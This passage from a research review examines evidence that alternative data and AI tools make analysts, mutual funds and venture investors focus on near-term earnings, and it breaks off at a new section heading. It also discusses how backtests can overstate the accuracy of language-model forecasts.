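| 1 to 2 years | 59% |
| 2 to 3 years | 49% |
| 3 to 4 years | 38% |
| More than 4 years | 31% |

Between the baseline years of 1983 to 1992 and 2017, informativeness rose by 11.5 percentage points for forecasts less than a year ahead and fell by 20 points for forecasts more than four years ahead. Each extra year of horizon lowered informativeness by an average of 6.6 points in the baseline years and 17.2 points by the end of the period. Over a third of the widening gap between the shortest and longest horizons came from better short-term forecasts, which harm nobody.

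The change also appears within industries and among individual analysts followed over time, so it does not simply reflect new kinds of companies or analysts entering the data. Its timing only partly matches the growth of alternative data. The first providers appeared in the early 1990s, but their numbers grew mainly from the late 2000s and passed 400 by 2020. The decline with horizon steepened faster after 2005, but it was already getting steeper in the mid-1990s, when analysts had little alternative data.

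### The StockTwits test

Frésard and colleagues used StockTwits to isolate the effect of one source of alternative data. StockTwits is a social network where investors post short messages about individual shares and can mark them "bullish" or "bearish". Between 2009 and 2017, about 280,000 users posted more than 40 million messages about some 5,900 US companies.

The test works only if StockTwits carries short-term information and analysts use it. A higher share of bullish messages about a company predicted faster growth in its sales and profits in the current and next financial years, but not after that. Analysts were also more likely to issue a new forecast after activity on StockTwits rose, even on days without other news. About 35% of analysts had the same surname and first initial as an account holder, though some of these matches are coincidences.

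A simple count of messages would have been misleading because people post more when a company has news, which analysts would have heard anyway. The researchers therefore measured how many users had put an analyst's companies on their watchlists, which people rarely change after signing up. They also calculated "hypothetical" messages by multiplying each company's usual share of all messages by the day's total. A company that usually attracts 0.1% of messages would be credited with 80 on a day with 80,000 messages, whether or not it had news.

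They then compared analysts covering companies that attracted many StockTwits users early with analysts covering companies that attracted them later or in smaller numbers. The data run from 2005, four years before the first messages, to 2017. For each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to StockTwits, informativeness rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points for forecasts up to a year ahead and fell by 1.5 to 1.9 points for forecasts more than two years ahead. It did not change for forecasts one to two years ahead. The loss of informativeness per extra year of horizon grew from about 16.7 to 17.5 points.

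This pattern matches the prediction, but the effect is small. A typical increase in exposure to StockTwits added 0.86 points to the loss per year of horizon, while the long-run trend added 10.6. Frésard and colleagues call the effect modest overall in the February 2021 version of the paper. It was larger, at 1.4 points, for analysts whose names matched a StockTwits account.

A single source among hundreds would be expected to have a small effect. Other sources may add to it, but multiplying 0.86 by the number of data providers would be wrong, because analysts have limited attention to divert and most datasets cover only some industries. SFI's *The Impact of Alternative Data on Financial Forecasting and Capital Allocation* (2026) attributes about 20% of the decline in long-term forecasting to alternative data but does not show the calculation. The similar figure in the 2021 draft, 19%, is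 the size of the StockTwits effect relative to the normal variation in the slope over the years, not a share of the decline.

The evidence for the multitasking explanation comes largely from which analysts changed most. As the forecaster model predicts, exposure to StockTwits widened the gap between near and distant forecasts more for analysts who covered more companies, and less for those whose companies' earnings were more stable from one period to the next. The effect was also larger where more of the StockTwits users following an analyst's companies described themselves as day traders or swing traders, who hold shares for short periods.

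Many of the companies that attracted crowds on StockTwits were probably young or fast-changing, and their distant earnings may have become harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the network. The researchers control for average company size, age and Tobin's Q, among other things, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They argue that any other cause would have to improve short-term forecasts, worsen long-term ones and follow the spread of StockTwits across companies. They think this is unlikely but can't rule it out. They also didn't observe how analysts spent their time. Foucault suggests more direct measures of effort, such as the questions analysts ask on earnings calls.

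### What else could have weakened long-term forecasts

If SFI's estimate is right, about four-fifths of the decline in long-term forecasting has other causes. One possible cause is Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that stopped companies from giving important information privately to selected analysts. Srinidhi, Leung and Jaggi compared the two years before the rule with the two years after it and found that analysts' private information became more precise in short-term forecasts and less precise in long-term ones. Managers' private remarks about strategy may have been more useful for forecasting five years ahead than anything the company published. SFI reports that Frésard and his coauthors plan to study whether disclosure rules contributed to the decline.

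In *Does Big Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (2020), an early version of the same study, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard suggested that long-run earnings may have become more uncertain because they depend more on innovation. In the 2021 draft, they respond that informativeness is designed to separate the quality of a forecast from the difficulty of making it, since it compares the remaining uncertainty with how much earnings vary across companies. The separation is only partial. Suppose five-year earnings vary by 100 units across companies and forecasts explain 40 of them, a score of 40%. If new technologies add 50 units of variation that no analyst could have foreseen, the same forecasts explain 40 units out of 150, and the score falls to 27% even though analysts are just as diligent as before.

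Analysts' pay may also have changed to reward short-term accuracy, and analysts may have become busier. In the StockTwits data, forecast quality fell more steeply with horizon for analysts who covered more companies, whether or not they were exposed to the network. The average analyst covered about ten companies in those data, compared with eight over the whole period from 1983. If workloads really rose, that could explain some of the trend independently of alternative data.

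The decline matters for companies if managers respond to it. According to SFI, a follow-up study by the same researchers found that companies in long-horizon industries such as shipping, mining and utilities invest less than they should. That fits the theory, though long cycles in freight rates and metal prices also hold back investment in shipping and mining.

### A generative AI tool for analysts

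Generative AI can help with forecasts at any horizon, unlike card payments or StockTwits posts. Mercury, FactSet's tool, answers questions in ordinary language from the company's databases, draws charts and makes presentations. *Generative AI for Analysts* uses Mercury's release in December 2023 to test how such a tool affects research. The paper's September 2026 version covers 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024, with reports by 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokers.

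The researchers used a language model to count the distinct sources, topics and analytical methods in each report, then compared reports that cited FactSet with those that did not, before and after the release. Relative to the others, reports citing FactSet gained 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods. Charts and other figure sources increased by 29%, but historical trend analysis by only 11%. The reports were also about 3 percentage points more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement, compared with an average of 29%.

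The forecasts became less accurate, however. *Generative AI for Analysts* compares an analyst's error with the median error of everyone who forecast the same company's earnings in the previous 90 days, then divides the difference by how much those errors vary. On this scale, accuracy fell by 0.157. If analysts' errors for a company typically vary by 10 cents a share, a forecast became about 1.6 cents worse relative to other analysts'. A new forecast normally beats those from the previous 90 days by 0.435, so the drop removed over a third of that advantage. Investors also traded less on these reports, with abnormal trading volume falling by about a fifth of its average.

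The researchers blame overload, since the tool produces more material that the analyst still has to check and reconcile into one forecast. They tested this explanation by splitting the sample in three ways.

| Split | Change in accuracy, busier analysts | Change in accuracy, less busy analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered: many or few | −0.17 | +0.04 |
| Size of team: small or large | −0.19 | −0.02 |
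| Companies whose forecasts changed that day: two or more, or one | −0.21 | −0.07 |

The losses among busier analysts are statistically significant in all three splits, and the changes among the others are not significant in any. But the difference between the two groups is clear only when analysts are split by the number of companies they cover. The difference is weaker in the other two splits, with one-sided p-values of 0.07 and 0.09. The evidence for overload is therefore reasonable, but weaker than it first appears from the table.

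The reports also contained more conflicting signals after the release, and reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. To check whether the information itself had got worse, the researchers gave the signals from each report, along with company accounts and recent consensus forecasts, to a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. The model's predictions were slightly better than the analysts' and did not get worse after the release, which suggests that the problem was how people handled the information. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that has last year's earnings and the current consensus could predict well while making little use of the new material. In a more direct test, positive and negative signals in the reports predicted later earnings as well as they had before the release.

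### Did the tool cause the change?

The researchers could not see who used Mercury, only whether a report cited FactSet. The share of reports that did so rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so some analysts began citing FactSet during the study, and they may have differed from those who already did. The results held when the researchers dropped analysts who switched, and reports citing Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ showed no similar change.

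The speed of the change is harder to explain. Reports citing FactSet had already gained 2.1 text sources by the first quarter of 2024, close to the average gain of 2.3 for the whole period. Yet FactSet's preview programme for AI products had just over 50 clients across banking, investment and wealth management even at the end of its 2024 financial year. Mercury may have reached analysts by other routes, and detection software rated these reports as more AI-like after the release. Still, some of the increase could come from other changes at brokers that were expanding their use of FactSet.

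Some analysts in the comparison group surely used ChatGPT or similar tools, which would make the estimated effects smaller than the true ones. This also complicates the accuracy result, because accuracy is measured relative to other analysts. If rival analysts improved faster with other AI tools, the FactSet group's relative accuracy could fall even if its own forecasts got no worse.

### Italy without ChatGPT, and what analysts say

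Evidence from Italy points the other way. Bertomeu, Liu, Liu and Ni studied how the accuracy of analysts there changed when the country banned ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. According to *Generative AI for Analysts*, they found that access to AI improves forecasts. The FactSet researchers think both results can be right, because ChatGPT mostly took over routine work such as summarising documents, which freed analysts' attention, while Mercury gave them more data to deal with.

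That is plausible, but it is a guess until someone compares the two kinds of tool among the same analysts. A one-month ban is also too short to show whether analysts turned their freed attention to the long term. Analysts mostly revise their long-term forecasts after annual results, as Frésard and colleagues note, so few would have changed during the ban.

Only 9% of professional analysts said that generative AI made their forecasts more accurate, according to Christ, Kim and Yip (2025), cited in *Generative AI for Analysts*. The same study found that 58% were reluctant to use it in their research and 55% had concerns about accuracy or bias. In a separate study of investors by Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2026), 54% of those who used generative AI to process information worried about its reliability, and 55% of those who did not use it were unsure or sceptical that it would help.

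People are poor judges of their own accuracy, so some of the 91% of analysts who didn't report an improvement may still have had one. The analysts' worries are more informative, since those who distrust a tool will spend more time checking its output. Checking should take less time as tools become more reliable, and the analysts' answers from 2025 may already be out of date.

### Has anyone shown the horizon effect for generative AI?

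The evidence for the horizon effect comes from alternative data, which seems to explain less than half of the decline in long-term forecasting. The FactSet study does not show whether generative AI has the same effect, because its main tests do not separate near forecasts from distant ones. The fall in accuracy could have come from forecasts of this year's earnings, of earnings three years away, or both.

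The decline in average accuracy may well have come mostly from current-year forecasts. That would contradict half of the prediction, since easier access to information is supposed to improve short-term forecasts. In the data that Frésard and colleagues used, almost half of all forecasts looked less than a year ahead and only about one in seven looked more than two years ahead. If the FactSet sample is similar, distant forecasts would have had to become much worse to cause the decline on their own. The overload result fits the model's multitasking cost better. In both studies, analysts who covered many companies were hurt most, which suggests that AI can make it harder for analysts to divide their attention among tasks even when it makes each task easier.

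Splitting the FactSet results by horizon would be useful but insufficient, because accuracy relative to other analysts would not show a decline if AI led the whole profession to neglect year-five forecasts. Forecast informativeness, which compares forecasts with actual earnings, would show it.

The other obstacle is the wait for results. An analyst who used Mercury in January 2024 to forecast a company's 2025 earnings could see the result in early 2026, so researchers can now test forecasts about two years ahead. The long-run loss of informativeness was largest for forecasts more than four years ahead, and researchers cannot test Mercury on those until 2028 at the earliest. By then, analysts will have replaced the tools of early 2024, so researchers may learn little from the results about the AI that analysts are using.

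Researchers could learn sooner whether analysts are neglecting the long term by counting how often they publish and revise long-term forecasts, and whether they do so less often after adopting AI. The FactSet researchers already used a language model to sort the contents of almost 47,000 report-company pairs by topic. The same method could sort each statement by the period it concerns, which would show whether the extra sources and charts are about the next quarter or the next decade.

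## Investment funds that adopted AI: trades, share prices and company investment

Huang and You's study is the most direct test of whether AI analysis shortens investors' horizons, because it traces the possible effect of AI from funds' trades to share prices and then to company investment. They studied 3,642 actively managed US equity funds and the 6,626 companies whose shares these funds held between 2010 and 2023. They define "long-term" earnings as those 9 to 12 quarters ahead, roughly the third year. Many research projects take longer than that to pay off.

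### Which funds count as AI funds

Funds rarely reveal what software they use, so Huang and You went by the people in charge. They had a language model search each manager's published biography for AI training, AI work experience, use of AI in investing, or AI-related certificates and publications. Any one of these was enough, but ordinary quantitative skills did not count, and the researchers checked the results by hand. A fund became an AI fund in the quarter when it first hired such a manager. By 2023 there were 172 AI funds, about 8% of the sample, with about 5% of the assets. (The researchers put those assets at $2.2 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with their average of $0.7 billion per AI fund.)

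A biography can show that a manager knows about AI, but not how the fund uses that knowledge. One manager counted as an AI expert had studied statistics with a focus on machine learning, and another had a doctorate in AI but had joined her firm in 1999. Funds without such a manager can also buy AI tools. In a 2024 survey by the consulting firm Mercer, which Huang and You cite, only 9% of investment managers had no plans to use AI in their strategies. If many of the comparison funds were also using AI, the study would understate AI's effect.

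### More trading and a shorter horizon

Funds traded more after hiring an AI expert. Huang and You measured turnover, the smaller of a fund's purchases and sales divided by its assets. Average turnover rose from 0.598 before adoption to 0.811 afterwards, while at matched funds it rose only from 0.600 to 0.607. But when they compared each fund only with itself over time, turnover at the adopting funds rose by 0.04 to 0.05 relative to the matched funds. Most of the larger increase probably reflects a different mix of funds in the data before and after adoption.

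Funds that trade more may still care about the long term, so the main test measures what happened to companies after funds bought or sold their shares. If a fund knows something about next year's earnings, earnings should grow faster that year at companies whose shares it buys than at companies whose shares it sells. For a company with $1 billion of assets, the table shows the estimated extra earnings growth, in dollars, that followed when a fund spent 0.27% of its portfolio on the company's shares, a typical difference in size between trades.

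| Buyer | Next year | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund without AI | +$0.24 million | +$0.02 million | +$0.07 million |
| AI fund | +$1.51 million | −$0.24 million | −$0.28 million |

AI funds' purchases were followed by about six times as much extra earnings growth in the next year as other funds' purchases, but by slightly slower growth in year three. These amounts are tiny compared with the usual variation in earnings growth, which is over $100 million for companies of this size. Other funds' trades barely predicted year-three earnings either, so the typical fund had little long-term insight to lose by adopting AI.

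Comparing adopters with matched funds before and after adoption gives a stronger result. On the same scale, the extra growth that followed adopters' purchases rose by $1.3 million for the next year and fell by $1.4 million for the third year, relative to the matched funds. The pattern also held among shares that a fund owned throughout, so it did not come from switching to companies whose near-term earnings are easier to predict.

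However, the adopters' trades had predicted year-three earnings unusually well before they hired AI experts. In that period, their purchases preceded $0.8 million of extra year-three growth, while the matched funds' purchases preceded slightly slower growth. The researchers did not match funds on how well their trades predicted earnings, so some of the later fall could be a return to normal after a good run. They found no significant difference in trends in the three quarters before adoption, but the margin of error for year three was so wide that the test could easily have missed a trend as large as the effect.

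A more basic problem is that every fund in the main data that adopted AI also changed managers at the same time. New managers, with or without AI expertise, often sell what their predecessors bought and bring their own style. Comparing these funds with ones that hired managers without AI expertise would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of a new manager, but the study does not do this.

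The results also depend on how an AI fund is defined. Huang and You tried a wider definition that added funds whose prospectuses described AI as part of their strategy or whose parent companies held patents on AI for investing. This raised the number of AI funds in 2023 to 239. The results kept the same direction, but the effects on next-year and year-three earnings each shrank by about 80%. This may be because some of the added funds advertised AI without using it, or because the original effect comes mainly from the kind of person who has an AI background and much less from the technology.

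### Instruments and two technology shocks

To deal with such problems, Huang and You used the instruments described in the first section, a fund's distance from AI hubs and its exposure to AI talent. They measured exposure by how many of the fund's managers in early 2010 had graduated from universities already strong in AI research. They also controlled for ties to elite universities and to universities strong in other areas of computer science, since such ties could affect trading in other ways.

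With the instruments, the effect on next-year earnings was nearly twice as large as in the simple comparison of AI funds with other funds, and the effect on year-three earnings was more than three times as large. This would make sense if the biographies measure AI use poorly, because measurement errors tend to make estimated effects smaller. But estimates can also grow when an instrument affects the outcome through some other route, so the increase doesn't show which estimates are closer to the truth.

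The researchers then looked at two events that made AI more useful to all funds at once. The first was the publication in June 2017 of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Funds that already had AI experts shifted further towards next-year earnings and away from year-three earnings, though the next-year result was only marginally significant. The date is a weak point because an immediate effect on stock picking would be surprising. The transformer's inventors built it for translation, and BERT, the first widely used transformer model for analyzing text, came out more than a year later.

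The second event was the arrival of satellite data. The company RS Metrics counted cars in retailers' parking lots from satellite images, and started covering different retailers on different dates. Once a retailer was covered, AI funds' trades in its shares predicted its next-year earnings better and its year-two earnings worse, but the change for year three was not significant. It is unclear how many of these funds had the data. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* that the typical customers were hedge funds and that mutual fund managers had not widely adopted the data.

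### Effects on share prices

AI funds held 3.3% of the average company's shares. Huang and You tested whether these holdings affected how closely a company's share price, relative to its assets, tracked its later earnings. Their estimates imply that if AI funds hold 6% of a company's shares instead of none, the link between its price and next year's earnings is about 9% stronger, while the link with year-three earnings is about 36% weaker.

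The long-term effect looks too large for such small holdings. The estimate that uses the instruments is even larger, and it implies that the link between share prices and year-three earnings would disappear once AI funds held about 4.5% of a company's shares. AI funds hold more than that in many companies, and it is hard to believe that those companies' share prices contain no information about year-three earnings.

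A stricter test raises the same doubt. Huang and You picked companies that gained an AI investor only because an existing shareholder, with at least 1% of the shares, hired an AI expert, and compared them with similar companies that never had an AI fund as a shareholder. After the hire, the link between price and year-three earnings vanished in the first group and grew stronger in the second. One shareholder's new hire seems unlikely to have caused all of that. The link was also already weaker in the first group during the three quarters before the hire, by 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.06 afterwards. None of the earlier gaps was statistically significant, and Huang and You treat this as evidence that the two groups had been moving in parallel. But the estimates fit equally well with a gap that opened before the AI expert arrived.

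Another measure of price informativeness uses returns instead of price levels, and captures how strongly a rise in the share price predicts later earnings. By this measure too, the share prices of companies with more AI investors predict next-year earnings better. For year-three earnings, the result is not significant when AI ownership is measured by the share of the company that AI funds hold, and weakly negative when it is measured by the number of AI funds. The evidence that AI funds make prices more informative about the next year is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make prices less informative about the distant future, which is the only one of the two effects that would do harm.

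### Effects on company investment

Managers can learn from share prices, so Huang and You also tested whether companies with more AI investors paid less attention to theirs. They used investment-Q sensitivity, which measures how strongly investment follows Tobin's Q, a company's market value relative to its assets. At companies without AI investors, an increase of 1 in Q was associated with extra spending on research and equipment worth 1.3% of assets. Where AI funds held 6% of the shares, the figure was about 1.2%, so the sensitivity was 8% lower. It was about 11% lower for research alone and 6% lower for capital spending. When they used the instruments, the combined fall was about 28%. Sensitivity also fell in the test based on existing shareholders that hired AI experts.

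Huang and You say that lower sensitivity to share prices does not necessarily make investment less efficient, because managers who notice that prices have become less useful can rely on their own information instead. A company that ignores a misleading price may even invest better than one that follows it. Investment would suffer if managers had no better source of information, or if they cared about the share price for other reasons, as they do in Stein's model.

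Read literally, their estimates imply that the typical company invests about 0.1% of assets less if AI funds hold 6% of its shares, compared with average investment of 3.8% of assets. The researchers did not design the test to measure the effect on the amount of investment, and AI funds may prefer companies that invest less. But an effect of that size would be far smaller than the investment gap between listed and private companies that Asker and colleagues found.

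### Prices before AI funds

Information was getting cheaper long before funds hired AI experts. If cheap information generally made prices less accurate about the distant future, the effect should have shown up in the late twentieth century. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, tested how well share prices predicted earnings one, three and five years later at non-financial companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The table compares companies in the same sector with the same current earnings. It shows how much more a company later earned, as a percentage of its assets, if its share price relative to its assets was one standard deviation higher.

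| Period | One year later | Three years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 1970s | 2.0% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| 1990s | 2.4% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 2000s | 2.5% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| 2010–2014 | 2.3% | 4.0% | – |

Share prices improved most as predictors of long-term earnings, the opposite of the horizon effect. Bai and colleagues estimate from the trend over the whole period that, between 1960 and 2010, prices became 60% more informative about earnings three years ahead and 80% more informative about earnings five years ahead. Prices also became better predictors of companies' research spending, but not of their capital spending. Companies with more institutional shareholders had more informative prices, and the gap grew over time. But most of the improvement came before 1990, so informativeness rose little during the period when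 computers and data became really cheap.

These results depend on the method and on the choice of companies. An early version of the paper, Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013), found no improvement in informativeness since 1960. Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2018), in *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?*, attribute most of the rise to the growing size of S&P 500 companies. When Bai and colleagues included all listed companies, informativeness fell. They attribute this to the arrival of many young, volatile companies, especially on Nasdaq in the 1980s. Even among all listed companies, short-term informativeness fell much more than long-term.

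Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, tried to isolate how much investors know about each company. Their model removes the effects of slower company growth and of share prices becoming more volatile relative to earnings, either of which can also make a price less informative. It then estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of the uncertainty about a company's earnings that investors' data removes. For large, fast-growing companies, this rose from 0.36 in the 1960s to 0.95 in the 2010s, the highest value the method allows. For large, slow-growing companies, it was 0.04 in the 1960s and 0.03 in the 2010s. For small, fast-growing companies, it swung widely between decades and ended lower than it began.

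In the model, information about a large company is worth more because an investor can trade more of its shares. As the largest companies grew, investors had more reason to study them. Investors may therefore use cheaper analysis mostly on companies they already know well. This is a different problem from a shift towards the near term, because investors might understand neither the next quarter nor the next decade of a small industrial company any better than before.

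The evidence on share prices does not refute Huang and You, because AI funds were negligible before 2010 and the data in these studies end in 2014 and 2016. It does show that cheap information does not always shorten the horizon of prices. It is also hard to reconcile with the decline in analysts' long-term forecasts over much the same period. Either investors did not rely on analysts to judge the distant future, or the two measures capture different things.

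### Fund managers who lost their edge

Investors who adopt new data can also change the behaviour of those who don't. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data?*, studied about 4,000 active mutual funds from 2009 to 2020, using the same satellite counts of cars in retailers' parking lots. They expected the data to make traditional managers' research less valuable if that research covered the same things, such as next quarter's sales. If managers knew about something else, such as the value of a company's investment in its brand, the data could help them trade on that knowledge with more confidence, because sales would be less uncertain.

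Satellite data made funds worse at picking stocks. Bonelli and Foucault measured stock picking by whether a fund held more than the market's share of companies that went on to do well. After satellite coverage began, funds' stock picking in the covered companies fell by about a third of its usual variation. The fall was about four times as large for funds based near a retailer's headquarters or main stores. These funds had presumably relied on local knowledge. The number of funds holding a covered company fell by about 20%, while the number holding a similar company without coverage rose by 10%.

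Share prices of companies covered by satellite data became more informative before earnings announcements. But the study tracked funds' returns for only a year, so it cannot show what happened to long-term information. The managers who stopped trading these shares may have been the ones who understood a retailer's strategy as well as its sales, and prices would then no longer reflect their judgement of either. This would fit Dugast and Foucault's model, in which cheap rough signals make careful study less profitable. However, the managers moved to companies that the satellites did not cover, and those companies may have gained from the extra attention.

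### Generative AI and hedge funds

Very little of this evidence, and almost none of Huang and You's long-term results, concerns generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and comparing a trade made at the end of that year with earnings in the third year afterward requires company results up to the end of 2025.

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on newer tools. It measures how well signals that ChatGPT produced from company information explain changes in a fund's portfolio. Hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned risk-adjusted returns 2% to 4% a year higher than those that did not, while other types of fund did not benefit. The gains came from the funds' AI talent and from ChatGPT's strength in analyzing information about individual companies. Prices became more efficient overall, though better-informed investors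 initially gained a larger advantage over the rest.

A general improvement in efficiency could still hide a shift towards the near term, because prices can absorb this week's news faster while reflecting less about a company's prospects five years out. Even so, Sheng and colleagues' result is encouraging, because a language model that reads about a company's products and plans has at least some of the information needed for a long-term view. The machine-learning systems in most of Huang and You's data depended more on learning from many past examples.

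Chen, Sialm and Xu (2025), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that AI-driven investing has grown steadily since the early 2010s and is concentrated in hedge funds, which Huang and You's sample leaves out. The 5% of assets in AI mutual funds therefore understates how much AI-driven money is in the market, and some of the effect that Huang and You attribute to mutual funds could come from hedge funds buying the same companies.

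Mutual funds may also have good reasons to adopt more AI. According to *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, the tenth of funds that relied most on machine learning beat the tenth that relied least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk, despite trading more often. If AI is this profitable, a 5% share is unlikely to last, and effects that are hard to detect today could become easier to detect.

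### Start-ups that look like earlier ones

Venture capital investors back young private companies and wait years for a return, so they should be less exposed to pressure for quick profits. They matter for research because venture-backed companies account for more than 92% of research spending and patent value among US public companies founded in the last fifty years, according to Bocconi University's *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*.

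In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli studied venture investors who adopted machine learning and similar tools to screen start-ups. They shifted towards start-ups whose businesses resembled ones investors had already backed, and became better at avoiding failures among them. But they became less likely to pick the rare start-up that became a major success. HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away from Breakthroughs* describes these missed successes as companies that later listed on a stock exchange or produced many patents.

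Avoiding failures can lower an investor's total return, as an invented example shows. Suppose an investor puts 1 into each of 20 start-ups. Twelve fail, seven return 2 each, and one returns 50, for a total of 64. With a screening tool, only six fail, but only half of such portfolios include a start-up that returns 50. The other surviving start-ups still return 2 each, so the average total falls to 52, even though the investor has half as many failures to explain.

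The investors still wait just as long for their money, so this is not short-termism in the usual sense. The cause is closer to the reason Huang and You give for AI's weakness at long horizons, which is that algorithms learn best from outcomes that have happened many times. Breakthroughs are rare and differ from one another, so past data contain few useful examples. AI tools can therefore shift money away from unusual long-term projects. Bonelli's evidence predates current language models, which can reason about a new business without having seen many similar ones. It is still unclear whether they pick breakthroughs any better.

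### Companies that AI might put out of business

By 2026, investors also had a reason to focus on the near term that was unrelated to cheap analysis. AI may destroy some companies' businesses, and it is hard to tell which ones. An investor who doubts that a software company will have customers in five years will rightly pay less for its distant profits.

The example project from the first section, which pays off in year five, is worth about 36 to its owners. If there is a 5% chance each year that AI makes the project worthless, its value falls to about 5. At 6% a year, it is worth nothing, and a manager is right to turn it down. Investment and share prices would then look more short-termist in the data, although nobody had given up any long-run value.

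Such doubts can also make prices less informative. Bai and colleagues' results for young Nasdaq companies show how this can happen when companies become harder to predict, even if investors work just as hard. AI disruption could have the same effect on established companies' share prices.

This is unlikely to explain much of what Huang and You found, because their data end in 2023 and they compared companies within the same industry and quarter, which removes any shock that hits a whole industry equally. But a repeat of the study with data from 2024 to 2026 would have to account for it, because AI will threaten some companies in an industry far more than others, and AI funds may be quicker to sell the threatened ones.

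If cheap analysis is responsible, prices should become more informative about next year's earnings and less informative about earnings three years ahead, and the change should be largest where AI investors own the most shares. If disruption is responsible, there is no reason to expect the improvement for next year's earnings, and exposed companies should be affected regardless of who owns them. Private companies have no share price for AI funds to influence, so if they cut long-term projects as much as similar listed companies do, disruption is the more likely cause.

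## Controlled tests of AI models on long-horizon forecasts and decisions

The claim that cheap AI analysis shortens horizons assumes that AI helps more with the next quarter than with the next decade. Researchers can test this on AI models without waiting for analysts or fund managers to change their habits. A useful test compares the model with the best alternative at each horizon and checks whether the model's lead shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. The comparison is needed because people, like models, may forecast the next quarter better than the next year. Few tests make this comparison, and those that do reach no further than about a year.

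### Forecasts up to a year ahead

In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2023, last revised October 2025), Li, Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 randomly chosen companies, together with the companies' accounts, and asked it to forecast earnings per share a year ahead. The model's average error was 7.6% of the share price, or $3.80 on a $50 share. The analysts' consensus error was a little over half as large. GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts got the direction of the change in earnings right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 71.1% for analysts.

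The model was more accurate a quarter ahead than a year ahead. Its forecasts were better at both horizons when it focused on the same financial measures as analysts, and worse when it relied on gloomy sentences in the press release. This suggests that the model's choice of evidence mattered at both horizons, but it doesn't show whether the gap in accuracy between the model and analysts was wider a year ahead.

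*Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?* (Pan, Cui and Yang, 2026) collected 2,845 forecasts that Google's Gemini Deep Research made between May and October 2025 of whether Nasdaq 100 shares would rise or fall. The forecasts were no better than chance over a week, a month or a quarter, and tended to follow the tone and prominence of what the tool found online. Share prices already reflect much of what investors know, so a model could analyse a company well and still fail to predict its share price. Even so, the forecasts showed no short-term advantage that could shrink over longer periods.

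Two other tests count against the assumption. *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026) tested a new machine-learning model that forecasts new customers, repeat orders and order size separately. Across 966 companies, its errors grew as the forecast period lengthened from three months to eleven, but it was more accurate than the other methods throughout. An older type of neural network lost accuracy much faster, so how quickly accuracy falls over longer periods depends partly on the model's design.

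*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Some models beat the market when the event was further off, though even these forecasts were short compared with the length of a research project. The market was more accurate in the final hours because it absorbed breaking news faster. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding news articles improved models' forecasts on some subjects but worsened them on others because the models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events.

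These tests mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and AI forecasting has improved since. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems scored about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores there date from 2024. But a contest with live opponents gave a similar result. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points a question behind ten professional forecasters, a gap that could easily be chance.

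These contests can score only questions that have been settled, so the summer results don't show how well AI forecasts several years ahead. Samaya's win over the Wall Street consensus, AI's best result in company forecasting, doesn't show this either, because it covered a single quarter. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent contest for earnings three or five years ahead.

### Why tests on past data mislead

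A backtest is a quick way to test a forecasting method. A researcher asks for a forecast from a past date and compares it with what happened. This works for a simple formula, but a language model may have been trained on text that describes the outcome. Suppose a researcher asks a model from 2023 to imagine that it is December 2019 and forecast an airline's profits for 2020. The model was trained on thousands of articles about the pandemic, so a low forecast could come from those articles rather than from skill at forecasting.

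*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews research which found that telling a model to ignore later events does not solve the problem. When a model answers a question about the past correctly, we cannot tell from the answer whether it worked it out or remembered it. Li and colleagues describe two subtler ways that later knowledge can leak into a forecast, which they call a "time-traveler's advantage". The model may have learned to associate phrases in an old press release with later success or failure, and it may apply methods of analysis that nobody had developed at the time.

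In *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT forecast US inflation much worse in real time than in a backtest. It was about as accurate as established methods when asked to forecast as if from past dates, but the forecasts they collected in real time were largely inaccurate and out of date. The good backtest would have misled anyone who relied on it, although some of the real-time failure may come from stale information, which a model with access to current figures could avoid.

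Outcomes in a model's training data are most likely to distort backtests of long forecasts. A researcher can test a recent model on next-quarter earnings by waiting three months, but a five-year backtest must start at least five years ago, so the model has probably read about most of the period. Backtests will therefore tend to overstate AI's ability most at the horizons where that ability is least certain.

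Removing names and dates helps if the data are only numbers. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025), a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, Chen, Green and colleagues did this when testing how OpenAI's GPT-4o ranks shares. Removing identifying details would be much harder in a test of long-term judgement, because a description of a company's products and plans usually identifies the company.

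### A system built to value companies for the long term

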